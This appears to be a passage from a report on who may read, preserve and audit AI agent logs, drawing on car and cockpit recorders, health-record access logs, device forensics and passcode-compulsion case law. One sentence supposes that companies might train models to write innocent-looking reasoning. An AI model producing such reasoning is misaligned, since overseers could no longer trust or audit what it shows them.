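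The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to sanction Tesla by entering judgment against it, or at least by treating the alleged defect as proven. An engineer on the Autopilot team had testified that somebody at Tesla probably took "affirmative action to delete" the company's copy of the data. Bloom called Tesla's failure negligent, but was not persuaded that the company had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. In April 2025, about three months before the trial, she ordered Tesla to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering and testing the data.

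With the snapshot, the plaintiffs' side could reconstruct what the car had detected. The video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer said the video showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed the system failing to warn McGee that the road was ending. The jury still had to decide whose fault the crash was.

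In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) asked the judge to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, partly because of how the plaintiffs had used the data dispute. The judge had ruled that the handling of the data after the crash couldn't justify punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla said this had inflamed the jury over a cover-up that the judge herself had found never happened. One of the plaintiffs' experts had told the press she thought the punitive damages were for the cover-up, which gives Tesla's complaint some support.

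Bloom refused the request in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she said the trial evidence more than supported the verdict. Tesla appealed, and in July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

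The case shows the risk of relying on a company's copy of a record. Even on the judge's more charitable view, Tesla held the file for years and wrongly told people it didn't exist, because it trusted a search of an index. A model provider could make the same honest mistake with an agent's transcript.

The local copy saved the case only because the police had kept the computers for five years and nobody had overwritten the chip. The Driver Privacy Act would have helped the plaintiffs very little, because they didn't own the car and the Act doesn't cover a manufacturer's snapshot. The bookkeeper's client is worse off, because the person whose conduct is in question has the laptop.

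Physical possession of a car may also give less access to its data in future. Fortune (2018) reported on an earlier Tesla crash in which US investigators needed the company's help to read the car's data, which was in a proprietary format. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he couldn't extract the data from a crash like McGee's today. A user whose agent software stores encrypted reasoning is in a similar position, because the provider holds the key to the file on the user's laptop.

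### Why cockpit recordings stay private

Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, engine power and the position of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder picks up the crew's conversation, the radio and background noise. Both record throughout the flight, overwriting their oldest data.

American cockpit recorders have generally kept two hours of sound, and in 2024 Congress ordered a move to 25 hours. Two hours can be too short. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the aircraft landed safely, but nobody stopped the recorder before it recorded over the event.

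After an accident in the United States, the recorders go to the National Transportation Safety Board. Its investigators can listen to the whole cockpit recording, but 49 U.S.C. 1114 bars the Board from releasing the audio. The Board publishes only the parts of a transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. Flight data has no comparable protection because it contains no voices.

Under a second statute, 49 U.S.C. 1154, people who sue after a crash normally can't use the lawsuit to obtain the recording or the unpublished parts of the transcript. A judge can examine the material privately and release more of the transcript if the published parts aren't enough for a fair trial. The judge can release the audio only after also finding that the unpublished parts wouldn't be enough either. Anyone who receives the material may use it only in the case. Under aviation regulations, the Federal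 Aviation Administration doesn't use cockpit recordings to fine crew members or take away their licences.

Most countries follow a similar approach under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. Paragraph 5.12 reserves cockpit recordings and several other kinds of record for accident investigation. A country may allow another use only if its designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. The Annex also requires countries to keep the audio itself from the public.

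The main argument for these rules is that crews will speak less freely if their words may end up on television or in a disciplinary hearing. Pilots have to be able to say "I don't understand what it's doing" without worrying about how it will sound. The rules also make it easier for pilots to accept a microphone in their workplace. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because there is no record of what pilots would have said without a recorder. Pilots in an emergency also have to talk to each other, regardless of who might later hear the recording.

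Private conversation can be evidence. The crew of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, which crashed on take-off from Dallas in 1988, chatted about unrelated subjects during part of the taxi and then took off without setting the flaps. Investigators cited poor cockpit discipline as a cause, which they could hardly have shown without a record of that conversation.

Courts sometimes decide that the parties to a lawsuit need a cockpit recording more than the crew needs privacy. After an Air Canada jet landed short of the runway at Halifax in 2015, passengers sued several defendants, including the aircraft's manufacturer, Airbus, which asked for the recording. Canada's Transportation Safety Board opposed the request. In 2022 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order giving the recording to the parties in confidence, because the public interest in a fair trial outweighed the recording's legal protection.

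### How much of this carries over to agents

Candour is a problem for agents too, though a model has no career or reputation to protect. As Korbak and colleagues suggested, companies that fear liability may train their models to write innocent-looking reasoning. Such training would affect every copy of the model, whereas a guarded pilot affects only one cockpit. Keeping reasoning traces from the public would relieve some of the pressure on companies. A rule like 1154 would relieve more, because it also limits what opponents can obtain in a lawsuit, but it would do so partly by disadvantaging people like the client.

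The user's candour matters as well. People who expect an employer or an opponent's lawyer to read their sessions will probably tell the agent less, or take awkward questions to a different agent.

The private review in section 1154 would suit the invoice dispute well. A judge, or an expert the judge appoints, could read the whole session and give the client only the messages about the payment. The bookkeeper's questions about other clients would stay private, and the bookkeeper wouldn't choose what to disclose.

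Other parts of the comparison are weak. A car crash is obvious when it happens. The event data recorder detects the impact, the police arrive, and the car is towed away, which often takes it out of its owner's control. But when the agent paid the fraudster, it reported success. The supplier might not complain for a month, and the laptop would stay on the bookkeeper's desk throughout.

Car recorders can keep so little because engineers know roughly which seconds matter. Agent software could use a similar trigger, permanently saving the relevant entries whenever the agent is about to transfer money and letting the rest expire. But its designers would have to decide how far back to save. An instruction to phone a supplier before paying a new account, for example, might have come at the start of a day-long session. The right period would probably be harder to set for agents than for cars, because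 office tasks vary far more than crashes do, and NHTSA still needed a study to establish that five seconds of pre-crash data was too short.

Vehicle and aircraft recorders differ from an agent's log even more in what they contain. A car recorder stores measurements of the car. A cockpit recorder is more like an agent's log because it records people talking while they work, but the crew know it is running and will stop after the flight. An agent's log can cover months of someone's working and private life, and can include the letters and accounts of people who never used the agent.

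Aviation can also investigate each major accident thoroughly because there are so few of them. A safety board would not send a team to investigate a case involving €8,400. Cars are the better model here, since ordinary crash investigators can buy the reader and use it in ordinary disputes. They can do this because Part 563 standardized the data and made the tool available to everyone. Agent logs are not yet standardized, and no tool for reading them is available to everyone.

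## Logs of who has opened a health record

Hospitals let many staff open many records because nurses change shifts, specialists give second opinions, and an unconscious patient may arrive in a department that has never treated them. Their software keeps an access log of who opened each file and when. The rules for car and aircraft recorders settle only who may look at the data. Once other people start reading the sessions on the laptop, the bookkeeper would also want to know who has opened them, which an access log would show.

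### What an entry contains

Suppose a ward clerk opens a neighbour's record out of curiosity. The log might contain this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | K. Larsen, clerk, Ward 6 |
| Whose record | Patient 30417 |
| When | 14 October 2026, 22:47 |
| Action | Viewed test results |
| Stated reason | "Appointment query" |

The software fills in everything in the log entry except the reason, which the clerk has to type and can make up. Even a made-up reason helps an investigator, who can check whether the patient had an appointment.

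Many systems don't prompt staff for a reason when they open a record. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2011) proposed showing patients the log entries without reasons, because most systems didn't record them and staff would lose time typing one each time they opened a record. About a fifth of those who had commented on the question thought an account without reasons would be meaningless. HHS did insist that entries be readable. It gave 201110101430JOHNANDREW3 as an example of an unacceptable entry, which means that Andrew John viewed a record at 2:30 p.m. on 10 October 2011.

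### Opening a record in an emergency

Australia's national system, My Health Record, lets patients lock their records with a code. *Are you using the My Health Record 'break glass' function appropriately?* (Haysom, 2021) describes a patient who had restricted access to their record and arrives unconscious after a car accident. The doctor can override the restriction without asking anyone first. The law allows this if the doctor reasonably believes it necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to someone and can't practicably get the patient's consent. It also allows overrides for serious threats to public health or safety. Each override automatically notifies the agency that runs the system, which can then demand an explanation.

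Waiting for permission to open a record in an emergency could kill the patient, so it makes sense to review the decision afterwards, but somebody has to do the review. In 2019 Government News reported that a national audit had counted 205 emergency overrides in March, up from 80 the previous July. Some of them suggested a possible breach of the law, but nobody had notified the Information Commissioner of any.

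The Australian Digital Health Agency (2020), which runs the system, says 8.2% of overrides involved a patient who had set access controls. Government News also reported that staff had used the function as intended in only those cases, which is probably too harsh. Staff can't tell beforehand whether a patient has hidden something, so a doctor might use the override when there was nothing to override. The agency still expects a justification for the other 92%.

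Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, later checked how well employers monitored their staff. Its *Handling of personal information* describes a survey of 150 general practice clinics and 150 pharmacies, all of which had used the override in 2022 according to the agency's log. Of those that replied, 65% said they hadn't used it. Only 37 gave the right number of uses, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Some kept their own list of overrides, but these lists seemed incomplete in all but one case. The regulator could discover this only because the agency had a separate log that the clinics and pharmacies didn't control.

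### How hospitals look for snooping

A large hospital's access log is too long for anyone to read, so software picks out entries for a privacy officer to examine. Simple rules flag staff who open the record of a colleague, a celebrity, or someone with the same surname or address. The software can also compare the log with appointments, referrals and shift rosters. If a nurse opened the record of a patient on the nurse's own ward, it was probably for work. If nothing in the hospital's other data connects the nurse to the patient, somebody should ask why the nurse opened the record.

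More elaborate software learns what is normal for each job and flags departures from it. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, for example, treats opening the records of patients who aren't in one's care as abnormal, and used simulated logs based partly on Norwegian requirements. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that tests on real access logs are rare, and that researchers haven't paid enough attention to practical problems such as false alarms. A good score on simulated logs is weak evidence that a system would catch real snoopers, because the researchers decided what the snooping looked like.

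### Warning staff by email

The evidence on deterrence is better. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large American academic medical centre whose monitoring system had caught them opening records without permission in the first seven months of 2018. The researchers emailed 219 of them, chosen at random, on the night they were caught. The email said the system had identified them opening a record for no known work purpose, and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

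Of the 219 people who got the email, 4 (2%) committed another violation, compared with 90 (40%) of the 225 who didn't get it. Those 90 people committed 326 further violations, 313 of which involved returning to the same patient's record. That looks more like following the illness of someone they knew than browsing at random.

The difference is far too big to be chance, but the trial covered only one hospital, and one of the researchers worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring. The hospital confirmed that every access counted was a real violation, but the trial doesn't show how many violations the system missed. Some of the warned staff may have asked a colleague to open records for them instead. Everyone in the trial had already broken the rules once, so it also doesn't show whether monitoring discourages a first violation.

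*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey of staff at a Taiwanese medical centre, found that the more monitoring staff perceived, the less the certainty of punishment affected their intention to follow the policy. The survey did not measure what staff actually did. Perhaps people who already expect someone to notice don't need much further threat of punishment. That would be a reason to tell auditors of an agent's records in advance that the user will see every entry they open.

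### What American patients can find out

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires hospitals and insurers to keep access logs. They must have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic health information (45 CFR 164.312(b)), and another rule requires them to review those records regularly. Neither rule gives patients a right to see the logs.

Patients have a narrower right under 45 CFR 164.528, the accounting of disclosures. They can ask for a list of certain disclosures from the past six years, with the date, recipient, type of information and purpose of each. The list excludes disclosures for treatment, payment and the organisation's own operations. It also excludes records opened by the hospital's own staff, because that is legally a "use" rather than a disclosure, so a patient could not use the list to check whether a clerk at the hospital had opened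 their record.

In 2009 Congress told HHS to expand the accounting of disclosures that patients can request to include those made through electronic health records for treatment, payment and operations. In 2011 HHS also proposed giving patients an access report naming everyone who had opened their electronic records, including staff. HHS argued that patients want to know who looked at their records, regardless of who employs that person, and that most hospital systems couldn't distinguish internal uses from outside disclosures. Under the proposal, a patient could limit the report to one person, such as a relative who worked at the hospital, over the past two months. Since HIPAA already required access logs, HHS expected hospitals to need few changes to their systems.

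Hunton's *HHS Pressured to Drop Access Report Provision in Proposed Rule* describes requests from the American Hospital Association and other industry groups to remove the report or heavily revise it. HHS's *Request for Information on Modifying HIPAA Rules To Improve Coordinated Care* (2018) summarizes the main objections, which were that commonly used systems couldn't produce the report, upgrades would cost too much, and patients would find little meaning in the result. Speakers at a public hearing in 2013 made similar complaints. By 2018, HHS agreed that the report would be an undue burden without telling patients anything meaningful, and said it intended to withdraw the proposal.

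The cost objection reflects a little poorly on the hospitals, because a hospital that can't list who opened a record will also struggle to review access properly itself, as HIPAA requires. The objection that the logs would mean little to patients is stronger. A week in hospital could produce hundreds of entries with names the patient has never heard, most of them belonging to people doing their jobs. Letting patients ask whether a particular person had opened their record would have solved much of this problem, but only for patients who already suspected someone.

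Patients may wait a long time for another attempt at an access report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) lists expected changes to the privacy rules, such as ending signed acknowledgements for privacy notices, but not an access report. HHS is also rewriting the security rules, and McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the projected date for final action has slipped by more than a year.

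### A missing log in Finland

A Finnish nurse with HIV worked at the public hospital that treated her. In early 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her illness. At the time, hospital staff could freely open the patient register. After she told her doctor about her suspicion, the hospital restricted her record to the clinic treating her and registered her under a false name.

In 1996 she asked the county authorities to find out who had read her record. They couldn't, because the hospital's system kept only the last five consultations, listed them by department instead of by person, and deleted them once the file went back to the archive. The hospital began logging every reader in 1998, after her complaint.

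She sued for damages and lost. The appeal court believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks but found no firm evidence that anyone had opened her record unlawfully. It ordered her to pay more than €5,000 of the other side's costs.

In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that Finland had failed to protect the applicant's private life. The Finnish courts had expected her to prove that her health record had been opened improperly, which only a proper log could have shown. The court said that tighter access rules or a full log would have put her in "a less disadvantaged position". It considered it decisive that the hospital's system didn't meet the security requirements of Finnish data protection law. It awarded her about €34,000, most of it for legal costs.

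The bookkeeper's client could face a similar problem, and it would be unfair if the bookkeeper could defeat the claim by keeping no record. But the judgment concerned a state's duty to protect patients, and the hospital already had a legal obligation to secure its files, so the judgment does not directly apply to a freelancer with no duty to keep an agent's log.

### Dates and reasons, but not always names

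In another Finnish case, J.M., an employee and customer of the bank Pankki S, learned in 2014 that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. The bank later dismissed him. In May 2018, four days after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply, he asked who had looked, when and why.

The bank gave a reason but refused to give names. J.M. advised a customer who was owed money by someone with J.M.'s surname, and the bank's internal auditors had wanted to know whether J.M. was the debtor and so had a conflict of interest. They had found that he had no conflict.

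In *Pankki S* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that people are entitled to the dates and purposes of such look-ups, even those made before the GDPR applied. They aren't normally entitled to the names of employees who were following the employer's instructions. The employer must give names only if the person can't effectively exercise their rights without them, and it must then also take account of the employees' rights. Someone who doubts the employer's explanation can complain to the data protection authority, which can demand the information.

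This is a reasonable compromise when staff are acting on instructions. It works less well when they are snooping, because their employer is the first to decide whether they were authorised to open the record and may prefer not to know.

Under the European Health Data Space Regulation, adopted in 2025, patients will be able to see online, free of charge, who opened their electronic health data, when, and what they opened. They can also get automatic notifications. The information must stay available for at least three years. A doctor may override a patient's restriction on access to protect someone's vital interests, but the patient must be able to find out easily that this happened. An EU country can withhold entries only in exceptional circumstances, such as when there is evidence that disclosure would endanger a health professional.

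This right starts on 26 March 2029 for patient summaries, prescriptions and records of dispensed medicines. It starts two years later for scans, test results and hospital discharge reports. It covers access through the services that health professionals use, so patients might not find out if a technician opened the database directly.

The American and European rules cover different parts of a log entry:

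| Right | Look-ups by the organisation's own staff | Reader's name | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accounting of disclosures | Not covered | Recipient's name | Yes |
| US access report, proposed in 2011 | Covered | Yes, where the system had it | No |
| GDPR, after *Pankki S* | Covered | Only if essential | Yes |
| European Health Data Space | Covered | The provider or individual | Not required |

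### Estonia's patient portal

Estonia has had a national health information system since 2008, and its patient portal shows patients a log of who has viewed their data. They log in with their national electronic identity and can also close documents to health professionals. Anyone who finds an entry they can't explain can ask the healthcare provider about it or complain to the data protection authority.

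The patient is often better than software at recognising a suspicious name. Software may have no data showing that a nurse is the new partner of the patient's former husband, but the patient will know. But many healthy people have little reason to check the log, so a snooper may go unnoticed for years. Automatic notifications would help, unless there were so many that people stopped reading them.

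### Logging whoever reads an agent's record

Anyone who audits an agent's record should likewise leave an entry that the user can see. If a court appointed an expert to examine the invoice payment, the entry could list the expert's name, the court order, the time, the messages the expert opened and any copies made. The bookkeeper could then object if the expert had opened another client's payroll or the bookkeeper's own questions about a divorce.

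Auditors should have to state a reason for opening a record, even though hospitals often don't require one. Typing a reason each time would be a nuisance for a doctor, who may open dozens of records in a day, but a dispute over €8,400 might lead to only one audit. If an AI model reads the records, the log should also include the questions people asked it. A program can read a year of sessions in a few minutes, so the list of files would show very little about what anyone wanted to know.

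In the US, police can require a hospital to leave their request out of an accounting while an investigation continues. The 2011 proposal would have required the hospital to add the missing entries once the delay ended. A similar rule for agents would let police examine a suspected fraudster's record without warning him, but ensure that he eventually found out.

Emergency access could work for agents too. Suppose the accounting firm's agent is still sending money to the fraudster and the bookkeeper is on a plane. The firm's security staff should be able to open the session at once, and someone outside their team should check within a few days that they read only what they needed. Australia's experience suggests the reviewer should work from a log kept by someone other than the security staff.

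Model providers that let staff read flagged conversations could show customers when their conversations have been read. Anthropic already logs its reviewers' access, but an internal log protects customers mainly against individual employees. Letting customers see the log would also give them some protection against the company.

A health record is mostly about one patient, but the bookkeeper's other clients also have an interest in who reads the log, and they aren't informed when only the bookkeeper is told that an expert has read a session. Under the GDPR, people can ask who the recipients of their data are, and an outside expert would probably count as one, but the clients would first have to know that the log existed. Notifying everyone mentioned in the log could reveal the dispute, so it would make more sense to notify only those whose information the expert opened or copied.

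### When one person controls the record and its log

Hospital logs work because the hospital, rather than its staff, controls the system. The clerk can open the neighbour's record but can't normally delete the log entry. On the laptop, the bookkeeper controls the session, the software that would log each visit, and the file that would store the entries. The bookkeeper has private matters in the record, as the patient does, but is also the one under suspicion, as the clerk is.

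A log of the bookkeeper's own visits would therefore be weak evidence. It might show that the bookkeeper opened the session the night after the payment, but a dishonest bookkeeper could delete that entry or open the file in a text editor that doesn't log visits. Tamper-evident storage could expose the deletion, but not the unlogged visit.

The auditor's access is also hard to log on the laptop. An auditor who copies the whole session to another computer leaves at most one log entry, however many times they read the copy. Hospitals have the same difficulty with printouts and photographs of screens, but their staff usually have to return to the system for new information. A finished session doesn't change, so the auditor has no need to return to the laptop.

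The audit log should therefore be kept where neither side controls it. The expert could read the session through a service run by the court or an independent company, which would record each message the expert opened and show the list to both the bookkeeper and the client. This would stop the expert from hiding an unnecessary search and the bookkeeper from inventing one to discredit the findings. A copy of the session would have to leave the laptop for the length of the audit. A bookkeeper who wouldn't accept that could watch the expert read the session on the laptop, which is slow but needs no special software.

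## Police searches and forensic examination of devices

A bookkeeper may be able to stop a client from reading the session for some time, but not police with a warrant. Police can seize the laptop and give it to a forensic examiner, a specialist in recovering and interpreting data. Losing €8,400 through carelessness isn't normally a crime, so police would want the log either to trace the forger or to investigate a bookkeeper they suspected of taking part in the fraud.

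### From seizure to a verified copy

ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition and preservation of digital evidence* (2012) is the main international standard for gathering and preserving digital evidence. Under this standard, people who handle evidence should justify their actions and work in a way that others can check and repeat.

Officers first identify the devices that could hold the record. An OpenClaw user's record may be on a server in another building rather than on the laptop. Officers photograph the equipment and anything on its screen. *Guidelines on Mobile Device Forensics*, published by the US standards agency NIST, also advises comparing the device's clock with a reliable one. If the bookkeeper's laptop runs six minutes fast, an approval given at 14:03 appears in the log at 14:09, so it seems to come after a payment that the bank timed at 14:04.

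Next, officers cut the device off from every network. NIST warns that incoming data can overwrite evidence and that someone may wipe the device remotely. Data that arrives after the seizure may also fall outside the officers' legal authority. This advice concerns phones, but isolation is just as important for a laptop that runs an agent, because an agent with scheduled tasks could keep working in the evidence room, adding entries to its log and perhaps paying another invoice.

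Switching the laptop off would stop the agent but also clear the laptop's memory, which may hold text that no program saved to disk. NIST recommends having a qualified specialist capture a computer's memory before anyone cuts the power.

The examiner then copies the whole drive. In *Digital Evidence Preservation*, another NIST guide, Guttman, White and Walraven (2022) recommend an image, a bit-for-bit copy that includes deleted text and other data the user can't see. Even connecting the drive to another computer can change it. Portland State University's *Forensic Imaging of Storage Media* explains that operating systems write to drives automatically. Examiners therefore use a write blocker, which lets their computer read the drive but not alter it. SWGDE's *Model Standard Operation Procedures for Computer Forensics*, from a working group of forensic specialists, tells examiners to work on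 the copy rather than the original if possible.

Agent software gives examiners an extra reason to work from a copy of the device. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) reports that OpenClaw deletes diagnostic logs more than 24 hours old when it starts up. An officer who opened the agent on the original machine could therefore erase the logs from the day of a payment under investigation.

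### Hashes and the chain of custody

The examiner calculates the image's hash as soon as the image is made. Anyone who later gets the same hash from a copy knows that the copy matches the image, so Guttman and colleagues see no reason for a court to prefer the original. They advise storing the hash where people with access to the evidence can't change it, and say that emailing it can be enough. They consider a blockchain too much trouble for most police evidence units.

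A failed hash check doesn't necessarily ruin the evidence. The examiner can use a backup copy. If the examiner also hashed the image in smaller blocks, the mismatch may affect only one block, perhaps one far from the payment log. A phone's data changes constantly while the phone is on, so two images taken one after the other will have different hashes, but NIST says that hashes of individual files generally stay the same.

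The chain of custody is the documented history of who held the evidence and what they did to it. It matters most before the examiner makes the hash. If the laptop sat in an unlocked office over a weekend and the lab copied it on Monday, a matching hash can't rule out that somebody edited the log on Sunday. The weekend would hardly matter if the lab had copied the laptop on Friday.

Neither protection covers changes made before the seizure. If the bookkeeper had already edited the records, the police hash would match the edited version, and only something like an anchor could expose the edits.

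The police should also copy the laptop's drive promptly. Most modern laptops use solid-state drives, which can become unreadable when left without power. Most drives last more than a year in that state, but Guttman and colleagues don't rely on them to last that long.

Evidence that is handled well can still be misinterpreted. ISO27001security, a guide to the standards, notes that the ISO/IEC guidelines don't cover analysis or the weight a court should give the evidence. NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022) warns that two examiners may find different parts of the relevant data because there are often several ways to search for it. The defence should therefore be able to have its own expert search the same image.

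### What examiners have recovered from AI software

In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested three programs for running AI models on a personal computer. Murtuza ran ten scripted prompts through each program on Windows and Linux, shut the computer down normally and searched the disk image. Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a Linux machine and took an image after each of a series of actions to see which files each action changed. They compared their results with earlier work by Dragonas and colleagues on the ChatGPT mobile app and by Walker and colleagues on AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building teams of agents.

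| Product | What examiners recovered | What they did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | All ten prompts and answers, with times | Nothing missing from the test conversation |
| Ollama | All ten prompts typed at the command line | The answers, and prompts sent by other programs |
| llama.cpp | Prompts included in the command that started it | Prompts typed after it had started |
| OpenClaw | Messages, tool calls, results and any reasoning the provider returned | A reliable copy of everything the model had in front of it |
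| ChatGPT mobile app | Messages, voice recordings and uploaded files | Reasoning |
| AutoGen | The agents' instructions and settings | Reasoning and a structured record of actions |

Using a local model therefore doesn't guarantee that the device holds a full record, or that it holds none. LM Studio is particularly revealing because it also stores requests from other programs, even though those requests don't appear in its list of chats. If the bookkeeper's agent used a model in LM Studio, the instruction and the forged email might still be there after the bookkeeper deleted the agent's own session.

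Murtuza suggests that choosing a program that leaves few traces may itself indicate technical skill and awareness of forensic methods. Inferring intent from that choice seems risky, since many programmers use llama.cpp because it is fast and free.

When a user deleted a session in the version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert tested, from early February 2026, the program only renamed the session's file and removed it from the index, so the file stayed on the device. OpenClaw now keeps transcripts in a database, so examiners would have to test the current version before assuming that it also retains deleted sessions.

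Their findings also show how an examiner could blame the wrong party. When OpenClaw's main agent gives work to a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the assignment as a message from the "user". An examiner who read only that transcript could conclude that the bookkeeper wrote "pay the new account today" when the main agent did. The main agent's transcript should contain the matching request to start the subagent.

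Ordinary programs usually leave the same traces each time they do the same job, but agents may not. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of notes. A missing scheduled job is therefore weak evidence that somebody deleted one. A tool call that appears in the diagnostic logs but not in the transcript is much stronger evidence of tampering.

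Gruber and Hilgert propose sorting an agent's actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent inferred from an ambiguous instruction, those it started on its own, and those nobody can classify. The instruction "Pay the supplier's invoice" didn't specify an account, so the payment to the fraudster probably counts as inferred. If the bookkeeper had pasted in the new account number, the payment would count as directly instructed.

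### Riley and the need for a warrant

In 2009, police in San Diego stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration and arrested him after finding guns in his car. They searched his smartphone without a warrant and found photographs and videos that helped link him to a shooting. American police had long been allowed to search whatever an arrested person was carrying.

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the rule letting police search items carried by an arrested person without a warrant doesn't extend to the data on a phone. Officers can keep the phone to prevent the suspect from destroying evidence, but they generally need a warrant to search its contents, except in an emergency. The Court reasoned that a phone can hold years of messages, photographs and browsing history, far more than anyone could carry in a pocket. The same reasoning fits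 an AI agent's log stored on the phone.

To get a warrant, police must show a judge probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime, and they must describe what they intend to search and seize. The bank's records would help them show that the laptop contains evidence of the fraud. They wouldn't need to show that the bookkeeper had committed it.

### Orders to reveal a passcode

A warrant lets police search an encrypted laptop but doesn't give them its passcode. Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody can be forced to be a witness against themselves in a criminal case. A New York court explained in *People v Manganiello* that this protection covers a communication only if it is compelled, incriminating and testimonial. A communication is testimonial if it states a fact or discloses information.

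Telling police a passcode discloses information. But prosecutors often rely on the "foregone conclusion" doctrine, which the Supreme Court introduced in a 1976 case about tax documents. Handing over a document can amount to saying that it exists, that it is genuine and that the person has it. If the government already knows all this, the person reveals nothing new by handing it over.

State supreme courts disagree about how the doctrine applies to passcodes:

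| Case | Could the state compel the suspect? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Commonwealth v. Davis*, Pennsylvania, 2019 | No | A passcode is in the suspect's mind, and the doctrine doesn't reach it |
| *Seo v. State*, Indiana, 2020 | No | Police didn't already know which files they would find |
| *Commonwealth v. Jones*, Massachusetts, 2019 | Yes | Prosecutors proved that the suspect knew the passcode |
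| *State v. Andrews*, New Jersey, 2020 | Yes | The state already knew that the passcodes existed and that the suspect had them |
| *People v. Sneed*, Illinois, 2023 | Yes | The state already knew the relevant facts about the passcode |

The main disagreement is over what police must already know. If they need to know only that the bookkeeper can unlock the laptop, a witness who has seen the bookkeeper log in might be enough. If they must know what is on the laptop, they could use the bank's record of the agent's payment as evidence that a log of that session exists. Describing the other sessions would be much harder, even though the same passcode opens them all.

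The view that police need to know only about the passcode fits the doctrine well, since the passcode is all the suspect has to supply. But it gives little weight to the fact that a passcode can expose years of someone's personal records.

### A thumb on the sensor

Courts have traditionally let police take fingerprints and blood samples because a suspect's body isn't testimony. Phones that open with a fingerprint have made this distinction harder to apply.

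In *United States v. Payne* (2024), a California officer used a parolee's thumb to unlock his phone. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found no violation of the Fifth Amendment. According to the Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?*, the court reasoned that the unlocking required no thought from Payne and resembled ordinary fingerprinting.

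The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *United States v. Brown* (2025). FBI agents ordered Peter Schwartz, a defendant in the Capitol riot cases, to unlock his phone, which he did with his thumb. Law360's *DC Circ. Cellphone Ruling Upends Law Enforcement Protocol* reports that the court compared this with a lie-detector test. By opening the phone, Schwartz had in effect told the agents that he controlled it, knew how to open it and used that finger as its password. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, notes that the court excluded the phone's contents and any evidence derived from them. Courts sometimes make an exception and admit evidence from an unlawful search if police acted in good faith. The D.C. Circuit refused to apply that exception because the government had given no support for extending it from the Fourth Amendment, which covers searches, to the Fifth.

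The facts explain part of the difference. The officer moved Payne's thumb, whereas Schwartz obeyed an order and chose the finger himself. The Ninth Circuit said its answer might have been different if Payne had been made to choose the finger. Still, it is odd for a constitutional right to depend on who moves the thumb, since police get the same data and the same evidence that the phone belongs to the suspect either way.

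The Supreme Court declined to hear Payne's case in 2024. Lexipol's *Compelling a Thumbprint to Unlock Phone Violated Fifth Amendment* lists other courts that disagree with the D.C. Circuit, including Minnesota's Supreme Court, and advises officers to ask a local prosecutor before compelling anyone to open a device.

### Landeck and the European Union

Customs officers in Austria found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel, and police seized the recipient's phone. The offence carried at most a year in prison. Police twice tried and failed to unlock the phone. According to the court that heard the recipient's complaint, the police had no authorisation from a judge or prosecutor, left the attempts out of their file and didn't tell him. He learned of the attempts only when an officer testified.

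The Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) held in *Landeck* that EU data protection law for police applies even to a failed attempt to open a phone. Otherwise, the law would protect people only after officers had got in.

The judgment lets police search phones when investigating minor offences as well as serious ones, if national law defines the kinds of offence precisely enough and the search is proportionate. Except in justified emergencies, a court or independent authority with the power to refuse or restrict access must approve the search beforehand. Police must tell the person why the search was authorised as soon as doing so would no longer endanger the investigation. The Austrian suspect already knew that police had his phone, so they should have told him before trying to unlock it.

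The Court also requires police to use a less intrusive method if it would work just as well. If they only want the forged email and its technical headers, the mail service may be able to supply both without exposing the bookkeeper's conversations with the agent. If they suspect the bookkeeper of helping the forger, they need objective evidence for that suspicion, and the mail service's copy won't show what the bookkeeper typed.

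*Landeck* didn't settle whether police can force a suspect's finger onto a phone to unlock it. According to Fair Trials, a campaign group, a higher regional court and the federal court in Germany have since let police do this under a law on taking photographs and fingerprints. Fair Trials argues that these rulings seriously misread *Landeck*. The objection has some force, because a law written for identifying suspects gives little guidance on when police may read everything on their phones.

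### British notices to disclose a key

In the UK, section 49 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 allows police to serve a disclosure notice on someone they reasonably believe has the key to protected data. They normally need a judge's permission. The notice must be proportionate and necessary for a purpose such as preventing or detecting crime, and police must have no other reasonable way to get the data in readable form.

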